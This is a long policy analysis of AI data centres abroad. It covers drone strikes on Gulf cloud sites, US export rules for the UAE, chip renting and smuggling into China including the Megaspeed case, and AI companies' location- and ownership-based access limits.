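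The failures quickly disrupted everyday services. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes more than 24 hours of disruption to banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf.

Cloud companies plan for breakdowns by dividing each region into zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that one can take over from another. The UAE region had three. Suppose each zone is down for one day in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons. Any two of them would then fail together on about this share of days:

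3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

That is roughly once in 900 years. But a single military attack can hit every zone at once, and the drones disabled two of the three on the same day. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this is why the usual backup arrangements failed.

Recovery has been slow. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* reports that Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and that at the end of April it expected repairs to take several more months. On 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline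 and that Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment. By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

Iran kept threatening the industry. On 3 April a general of its Revolutionary Guards published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE. He said Iran would strike the site if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time the Guards had named a particular installation for destruction. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

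A ceasefire agreed on 17 June collapsed in July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Just Security treats this new strike as fact, but according to BTW Media, Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed it. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was already offline. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East if Washington resumed military action, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. Saudi Arabia also faces a threat from the Houthis in Yemen, whose truce with Riyadh broke down in July. MEED's *Houthi truce collapse widens Gulf risk map* (2026) quotes analysts who expected new missile and drone attacks on airports and energy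 sites.

Iran said it hit Amazon because the company supported the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington is to blame because it turned commercial buildings into military ones. Keeping military work out of a data centre might therefore make it a less attractive target. But Rezaei threatened sites because Americans own them, regardless of what the sites are used for.

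Drones struck two data centres in the UAE in 2026. DW puts the number of working data centres there at between 35 and 58, so 3 to 6% were hit. If a year like that came once a decade, a data centre's average risk of being hit would be 0.3 to 0.6% a year. That is close to the war-insurance premium that Just Security assumes, 0.5% of capital spending, which would be $150 million a year for Stargate UAE. Stargate's risk is probably higher than average, because it is far larger than most data centres in the country, it is next to an air base, and Iran has published its location.

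### The decision of 10 July 2026

Three days after the incident that ended the ceasefire, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) freed much of the UAE's AI industry from chip licences. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country out of group D:4 and into A:5, a group that contains many of America's closest allies. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted these buyers:

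| Buyer | Condition |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes their subsidiaries |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes large training sites in the region, isn't on the list.

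BIS gave several reasons, including decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls, which a resident American export control officer helps to monitor.

Just Security objects that it is "not clear what the United States got in return". The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Meanwhile, the United States gave up the conditions it used to write into each licence, including limits on remote access from China, and so lost much of its ability to see what happens inside the sites. The article predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for the same treatment. Two of its authors also worked on Carnegie's estimates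 of data centre costs, so the article and the estimates should not count as independent evidence against building in the Gulf.

The administration can reply that the UAE had already given something in return. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, Emirati money was going into American data centres, and the country had sided with Washington in a war that brought missile attacks on its own cities. Other American rules still forbid certain uses and users. G42's approval also lasts less than nine months, after which it must apply again unless it has become an American company. Until then, the 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE have room for about 100,000 chips, so G42 can't install millions there, however many the rule would let it buy.

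The Emirati case is more commercial. In the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Hassan Alnaqbi, Khazna's chief executive, compares the data centres to the airline Emirates, which made the UAE a global stopover. Supporters also point out that most of the campus is meant for American companies. UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the country's case, describes Stargate UAE as dedicated to providing those companies with compute.

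These replies answer the charge that Washington got nothing, but they don't explain why it gave up the conditions. BIS could have rewarded a wartime partner with quick approvals while still requiring reports, inspections and limits on Chinese customers. An expiry date doesn't replace those terms, because chips that arrive before April 2027 will stay in the UAE whatever BIS decides then.

### What each safeguard stops

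The usual proposals for making foreign sites safer address different dangers:

| Safeguard | Theft | Local law | Host's leverage | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | No effect, or worse |
| Vetted staff | Stops some insiders | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Frontier weights kept out of the country | Stops theft of those weights | Leaves no weights to seize | Helps | No effect |
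| Inference only | Protects research and unreleased models | Users' questions still exposed | Helps | Limits the harm |
| Air defence and stronger buildings | No effect | No effect | May add to it | Helps, unreliably |

An American operator is the most useful general safeguard because it can control accounts, watch for strange traffic and shut the system down. But Rezaei's threat suggests that an American name on the building may also attract drone attacks. Vetting helps most against people recruited by foreign intelligence services and least against hackers who never enter the building. Someone also has to check the vetting, and CEPA describes the American agency that enforces such conditions as understaffed and underfunded.

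Keeping a frontier model's weights out of the country is the surest protection against theft, but it also means data centres there can't run the model. They could still run older models, open-weight models or a local company's own software. That would be enough for many hospitals and ministries, but not for a country that had been promised frontier AI within its borders.

An inference-only rule lets the site run frontier models after their release and keeps the company's research at home. The rule has to define inference precisely, because AI companies also use a lot of it to develop new models, and Brookings counts that work as sensitive too. The main benefit of the rule is that customers can move, as Amazon's customers did. If a site goes down or the host country becomes difficult to work with, the operator can send requests to another country where it has spare chips.

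The UAE is redesigning the campus to protect it from drones and missiles. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would probably become a network of sites across the country. The authorities were also considering putting some buildings underground, and two people said the facilities with the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. If the capacity were split equally among ten sites, a strike on one would take out only a tenth of it, but all ten would need guards and vetted staff. A dispersed network also suits inference better than training, which needs its chips in constant contact. Brookings doubts that any of these measures would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, and even an underground data centre needs power lines and cooling above ground. Protecting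 American sites with American interceptors would also create the security commitment that Brookings worries about.

### Deciding by workload and jurisdiction

Brookings thinks governments should ask "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions", rather than whether frontier AI belongs abroad. A decision would depend on what the site does, who owns and runs it, how the host's laws and interests fit with America's, and which weaknesses a contract or better engineering could fix. The August 2026 paper only sets out these questions. Brookings plans to publish the full method over the following nine months, with funding from Google's charitable arm. The questions are already specific enough to apply to two cases.

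Take first a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi where an American company trains its next frontier model. The work can't be done without the weights, so keeping them out of the country isn't an option. The site would also hold research that the company has shown nobody. An American operator and strict limits on outgoing traffic would reduce the risk of theft, but neither would help against a missile. A copy of the half-trained model in another country would save the work already done, yet the company would need a second cluster of about the same size to continue, and few have a spare one. If Carnegie's cost of delay grows in proportion to a site's size, an outage as long as Amazon's would cost:

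$5.43 billion a year × 198 ÷ 365 days ≈ $2.9 billion

That leaves out the destroyed chips and the lead lost to competitors. Before the war, the company would have finished building about two months sooner than in Texas. This seems a bad trade, and probably would be even if the fighting stopped for several years.

The safety of a data centre abroad depends heavily on the country. The same training site in Norway would face similar hackers but a much smaller risk of missile attack than in the Gulf, and Norway is a NATO ally with independent courts. An American government could reasonably allow the site if it had an American operator and regular inspections.

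Suppose an American cloud company runs a released model for local banks and clinics at a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, about the size of the one Khazna has just finished. The weights are still worth stealing, but rivals can already study the model's answers, and the model loses value as newer ones appear. Losing the site for six months would be expensive but not a strategic setback. Customers could switch to a data centre in Europe and wait a fraction of a second longer, if the law let them send their data there.

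Such a site looks acceptable if the American company controls the machines, newly released models stay out until the security has passed an outside test, and every customer's data has an up-to-date copy in another country. After Iran's attack, Amazon customers with backups elsewhere could start again in March, while those who had kept everything in one damaged zone lost it. Military customers should use other sites, since Iran gave Amazon's work for the American armed forces as its reason for attacking.

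## Do limits on chips and rented computing power hold?

A data centre abroad can be safe from theft and missiles and still help a rival if a Chinese company rents its chips. To get powerful American chips, Chinese AI companies can buy certain types under a US licence, rent chips in another country over the internet, or buy smuggled ones. Smuggling has always been illegal, but renting was generally legal until November 2026 and probably gave China far more computing power that year than licensed sales did.

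### Licensed sales

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what customers have received for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The buyer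 must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Once the chips are in China, American officials will find it hard to check how data centres use them.

The same rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' purchases outside China. Alibaba could therefore win approval to install H200s in Hangzhou but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because American officials would have a better chance of inspecting the chips in Malaysia.

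Licensed chip sales to China have been small so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. OpenAI's Abilene site alone has more than twice as many chips, and better ones.

### How much China rents and smuggles

The main conclusion of the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is that the amount of computing power Chinese companies rent is unknown. It estimates that they could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million of the world's H100-equivalents through the cloud. The estimate starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. The main American cloud providers hold about 16 million of them, and American AI labs rent a large part of that.

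The top of that range is implausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought legally, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the total is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies can't be renting 9 million.

Smuggling is also hard to measure because the people who know the numbers have reason to hide them. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year at the middle estimate, and the plausible range was 1% to 40%.

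Epoch AI later used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. One starts from a database of alleged smuggling cases in 2024 and 2025, leaves out attempts known to have failed, and adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for unreported cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the size of their deals. The results overlap substantially. Before any adjustment, the allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself.

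Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The other estimates allow a rough check. If 300,000 is a quarter of the legal and domestic supply, that supply is about 1.2 million. Adding the lowest estimate for rentals gives:

(300,000 + 670,000) ÷ (300,000 + 670,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 45%

If Chinese companies rent twice as much, the share rises to about 58% and China's total rises to 2.8 million, which matches ChinaTalk's estimate. So "almost half" is reasonable and may be a little low. But the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures come from different dates and Epoch AI's black-market method draws on an earlier estimate that Grunewald co-wrote.

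The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure for smuggling. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, that would be about 750,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count unless smuggling accelerated in 2026 or most of it never became public.

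Rented and smuggled chips make up a large share of China's computing power, but the total is small. Even with them, China would have 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the 20 million sold since 2022. Without any controls, its companies could have ordered from Nvidia as freely as Microsoft does. The limits have therefore kept China far behind in computing power, but they have not been tight enough to stop a determined Chinese lab from assembling a large cluster.

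### Megaspeed

The best-documented case involves both renting and alleged smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

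Grunewald lists reasons to doubt that Megaspeed was independent. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China. A lender can have great influence over a company without owning any of it, and a rule based on headquarters location does not cover that influence.

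US officials also suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but couldn't find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were in those warehouses. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

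Nvidia's later account may be correct, since a company can buy servers before it has a building to put them in. But at Megaspeed's average price the missing chips were worth about $1.7 billion, and it would be unusual for a cloud business to leave that much equipment in warehouses while it loses value. Nvidia also had an interest in the answer, because it had sold the chips. An independent count of serial numbers would be better evidence than either company's statements.

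Several governments are now investigating. The Commerce Department began the American inquiry, and the Justice Department took it over after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials about the case. Megaspeed says it is cooperating with US inspections, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without chips, which suggests that nobody ever installed chips there. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country.

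In a separate, larger allegation, two people told The Information, an American news site, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

In another case, American prosecutors in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro of illegally sending AI servers to China. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, servers worth at least $2.5 billion went to OBON, a company in Bangkok. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred, so anyone comparing the two figures could have asked where the servers were going.

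### The gap that the May 2026 guidance left

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is. But the guidance allowed genuine data centre operators who were otherwise obeying the rules to keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice".

The guidance covered who could receive chips but not who could rent them. A Chinese company whose Singapore subsidiary couldn't buy chips could still rent them from a Singaporean owner. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014, when few people expected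 rented chips to affect the balance of power.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the bureau was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice. The Megaspeed scandal then made closing the gap politically urgent. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

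The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen that happen before. This suggests that the White House didn't trust the bureau to write the rule, though the bureau still has to enforce it.

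### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule restricts chip rentals indirectly. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The licence requirement applies when chips change hands or cross a border, so it's less clear how far the rule covers chips that an American company installed in Virginia and never exported.

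"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. For the H100 the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
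| A chip at the January 2026 ceiling for China | 21,000 | about 570 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

At Abilene's ratio, 330 chips would use about two-thirds of a megawatt. That is plenty for a business that wants to run a model for its customers, but far too little to train a frontier model. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 760 H100s and gets 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, which is about 990 trillion operations a second. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 operations of training. To reach that, the lab would need:

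10^26 ÷ (760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds, or more than ten years

It would need nearly 40 times as many chips to finish in 100 days. An obvious way around the limit would be to rent 750 chips in each of 40 places, which the clause on "linked data centers" is meant to prevent. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single site or to several sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, so sites that worked together on one would probably count as linked.

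Inference is easier to divide among sites than training. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of 40 unconnected operators and run a separate copy of its model at each. It would then have 30,000 chips abroad with no site above the threshold. Each operator would have to serve no other Chinese customers, because the rule appears to count all Chinese customers at a site together. The threshold is therefore much better at preventing training abroad than at preventing inference.

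A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape liability by refusing to look. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. But an exporter that asked sensible questions and received convincing but false answers may have broken no law.

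The controls still apply after the first sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them above the threshold to a Shanghai company, the change of use can require a licence, even if the operator got the chips from someone else. The controls also cover American chips built into foreign-made servers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, which Stan says will happen monthly. A Malaysian cloud company in Johor therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor there does not. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American company that wants to rent Alibaba more computing power than the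 threshold is still subject to the control on remote access.

Operators whose data centres already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one must stop or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters little at first to an operator whose servers are new, but most operators want to expand.

The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. This spares a lot of ordinary business, but chips used for recommendations can also run other AI work, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

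### What enforcement needs

The first requirement is that exporters find out who owns a buyer and data-centre operators find out who is using their machines. In most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had an obvious use for. Customer checks could catch many such buyers, if sellers were willing to lose the business. Checks work less well when a respectable firm rents computing power and quietly rents it out again to someone in China, because the operator might know only about the respectable firm. This would probably break the rule, which covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies.

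Location checks address smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it. No signal in optical fibre travels faster than about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen:

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 26 milliseconds

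A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. Relaying the message through another machine only adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key and lets a different machine answer, or if the chip is never online, though in that case the inspector at least knows which chip to look for. The check also works only on chips whose maker has built it in. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia was increasing its chip tracking in South-East Asia in early November.

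Location checks do not limit renting, because a rented chip in Johor is exactly where its owner said it would be, and the signal delay used to check its location does not show who is using it. Customer checks and location checks therefore partly cover each other's gaps, and a government that relied on only one would leave either smuggling or renting unchecked.

Inspectors are useful even in small numbers, as long as they choose what to look at. Suppose that 37% of a company's chips are missing, as in Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed. An inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the import records and asks to see those chips. The chance that all ten are there is:

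0.63^10 ≈ 1%

An inspector could almost certainly discover in an afternoon that a large share of the chips was missing, but a small share would take far more checking. If only 2% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 150 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing. Inspections also can't detect chips that are removed the following week, and an operator who gets long notice can borrow servers to replace the missing ones. The US agency that would have to send the inspectors is short of staff.

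American inspectors can't enter a Malaysian building on their own authority, so they need the host country's help. The host can provide customs records and police who have the power to search, as Indonesia did. But police usually raid after the chips have gone, and although a host can punish smuggling under its own customs law, it may have no law against renting computers to a Chinese company. To encourage cooperation, the rule includes threats of penalties. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or the blacklisting of their companies.

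### Objections

Industry's legal objection concerns fairness to companies that followed the old rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier data centre deals were legal "contestable". Given the opinions of 2009 and 2014, an operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 had good reason to think it was allowed. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. Cloud companies routinely connect their data centres so that one can take over from another, and this could now push a network over the limit. Ang reports that Serene Nah, the Asia-Pacific head of the data centre company Digital Realty, said at an event in Singapore, "It's still an interim rule." Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and the government may still change the details.

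The South-East Asian governments have responded carefully. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect investment. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and didn't want to be "a hub for transshipment". None of them defended smuggling, but all have data centre industries to protect. They can fairly complain that the exemption for American companies puts local firms at a disadvantage even if those firms have done nothing wrong.

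There is also a security argument for letting Chinese labs rent computing power. A cloud provider can see how much a customer uses and can cut off access in a crisis, but the US government can't switch off a chip smuggled into China. If the new rule pushes Chinese labs from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States will know less about their work and have less control over it. The argument fails if providers don't monitor usage or wouldn't report what they found, and the wide range of the rental estimates suggests that this was usually the case. Requiring providers to report large Chinese customers would have kept the advantages of renting, but those customers could still have trained AI models.

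### Early effects on Chinese developers

Some Chinese companies contacted data centres abroad to reserve capacity ahead of the rule, according to a Reuters article of 12 November that cited three unnamed people and is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). One large Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to do the same, the article said. Reserving early may not have helped them much, since the 90-day deadline also applies to existing services.

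Alibaba warned on the day the rule took effect that it could affect plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But revenue from the company's AI cloud and computing services had grown 53% in a year, to about $9 billion in the July–September quarter. Much of its AI revenue comes from customers in China, and it designs its own chips, so it is in a stronger position than a small lab that rents everything it uses.

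AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Sellers are taking the rule seriously, but this figure doesn't measure how much computing power China has lost, because some deals may resume under a licence and some customers may find another supplier. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and keep running inference abroad, which the threshold would encourage.

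Developers that move training to China need chips there, and licensed H200s have been arriving slowly. Smuggled chips are an alternative. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a well-known developer was already using smuggled hardware while it could still legally rent abroad, and it now has more reason to use such hardware.

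### What would show whether the rule works

The first useful figures will come after 17 February 2027. The bureau could publish how many data centres applied for licences to serve Chinese customers, how much computing power they reported and how much it approved. Even a total without company names would narrow the range of 670,000 to 9 million. A very low number of applications could mean either that Chinese customers had left or that operators were hiding them. Comparing the applications with vacancies and electricity use in Johor would help show which, because a data centre that had lost its main tenant should use much less power until it found another.

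The best measure of smuggling would be the share of randomly chosen chips that inspectors can find, checked every few months in the same countries. A cheaper additional test, which OBON would have failed, is to use customs records to compare the servers a country imports with the data centre capacity it has for them.

The price of renting an Nvidia server inside China would be a better measure of the rule's overall effect. If the rule cuts China's supply, that price should rise relative to the price in Europe and stay high. If it doesn't, Chinese developers have probably found replacements through smugglers, licensed sales or Huawei. Counting Huawei's output and the licensed H200s would largely show which of these sources they used. Growth in Chinese training runs would be a slower and less reliable sign, because a lab can release a strong model even when the controls are working, either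 by training on fewer chips for longer or by finding a more efficient method.

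## Do company limits on who may use a model hold?

A company in Shanghai that can't buy or rent enough American chips can still use them indirectly, by sending requests to a model that runs on them in Virginia. US export law doesn't forbid this for most models, so the AI company itself has to refuse the customer, which requires knowing who the customer is.

### Whom the companies refuse

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves and says it keeps no public list of the rest. *Supported countries and territories* leaves out China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. Google's list for its Gemini models is nearly the same, except that it includes Venezuela and leaves out Afghanistan and Myanmar, which OpenAI serves. Both companies obey the same American laws, so differences like these come from company choice.

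| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places left out | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others | The ten listed above | The same, minus Venezuela, plus Afghanistan and Myanmar |
| Stated grounds | Legal, regulatory and security risks | None in the list | None in the list |
| Test | Location, and ownership for organisations | Location and country of payment | Location |

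The four countries for Anthropic come from Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Google's list covers one product, and Google invites people in unlisted countries to try Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, so it doesn't necessarily refuse all access to those countries.

Sanctions law explains part of the overlap. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Access*, a post on the technology blog The Day After AI, attributes the exclusion of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba to US export controls and Treasury sanctions. Washington ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, but about a year later Syria was still missing from both lists. Sanctions only partly explain the exclusion of Russia and Belarus, because they cover many of those countries' banks and companies but not every resident. China's exclusion is mostly the companies' choice. The Free Press Journal, summarising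 a Financial Times investigation, notes that Chinese companies' use of Claude reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but no American or Chinese law.

All three companies normally restrict access by location rather than nationality. A Chinese student in Paris can use all three services, but a French student in Shanghai can't. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude app to people "physically located" in a supported region. For people who use Gemini through Colab, Google's online programming tool, Google has applied the limit to the region of the rented machine rather than the user's location. When the US government demanded a nationality test in June 2026, Anthropic had no way to apply one.

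Anthropic has added its own limit based on ownership. It says it is the only frontier AI developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China, according to The Free Press Journal. If so, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can still buy from Anthropic's competitors.

### The 50% line through two layers of companies

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. One way to measure the Shenzhen company's share of the Singapore firm is to multiply:

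0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

By that calculation, the firm is below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company has a majority of the votes in the Dubai company, which has a majority of the votes in the Singapore company, so in practice the Shenzhen company controls both. If each majority stake counts as full control, the firm is over the threshold. The US Treasury counts this way when it applies its own 50% test to companies with sanctioned owners.

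Anthropic counts indirect ownership but doesn't say how it calculates it. The method hardly matters in this case, because the rule bars any firm that Shenzhen controls through ownership, whatever the percentage.

If the Shenzhen company's stake in the Dubai company were only 40%, the multiplied share would fall to 28% and the first link in the chain would no longer be a majority, so neither method would flag the firm. The Shenzhen company may still control the Dubai company if a hundred small investors hold the other 60%, but not if one Emirati fund holds it. To find out, Anthropic would need the private Dubai company's shareholder register and perhaps its loan agreements, since lenders can also have influence, as Alibaba reportedly did over Megaspeed. A customer who signs up with a card and an email address provides none of these documents.

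### How a company can tell who is asking

Companies put together several clues, each of which can be wrong in both directions:

| Clue | Barred user let in | Permitted user shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The request arrives through a permitted country | A lawful customer's traffic passes through a server elsewhere |
| Payment | Somebody abroad pays | An émigré has only a card from home |
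| Phone number | The number belongs to someone else | A refugee has kept an old number |
| Identity document | A permitted person lends their name | The applicant has only temporary papers |
| Company records | A shell company hides the parent | The register still names an owner who has sold |
| Patterns of use | A patient user keeps to ordinary volumes | A research team sends thousands of similar test questions |

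Errors with network addresses are easy to find. In *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, a post on Google's cloud forum, developers in Melbourne say Google refused their requests as coming from an unsupported location. Australia is supported, but the requests went through Cloudflare, which has servers in many countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling, and that the error can continue after they return home. OpenAI also blocks anyone who pays from an unsupported country, wherever they live.

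Identity documents are harder to fake but exclude more people. Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which a contractor called Persona collects. It doesn't accept digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs or student cards. Genuine people also fail for mundane reasons. University of Michigan's *Succeeding with Persona ID Verification* advises the university's users to try a phone instead of a webcam, and to check that the university has their correct name and date of birth. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* offers no exceptions for people who can't comply. Even a perfect passport check can't settle whether someone may use a model, because a passport doesn't show where its holder is or who employs them.

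Small error rates matter when most customers are lawful. Take a million accounts, of which 1% belong to barred users, and a check that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

Barred users caught: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

Lawful users flagged: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

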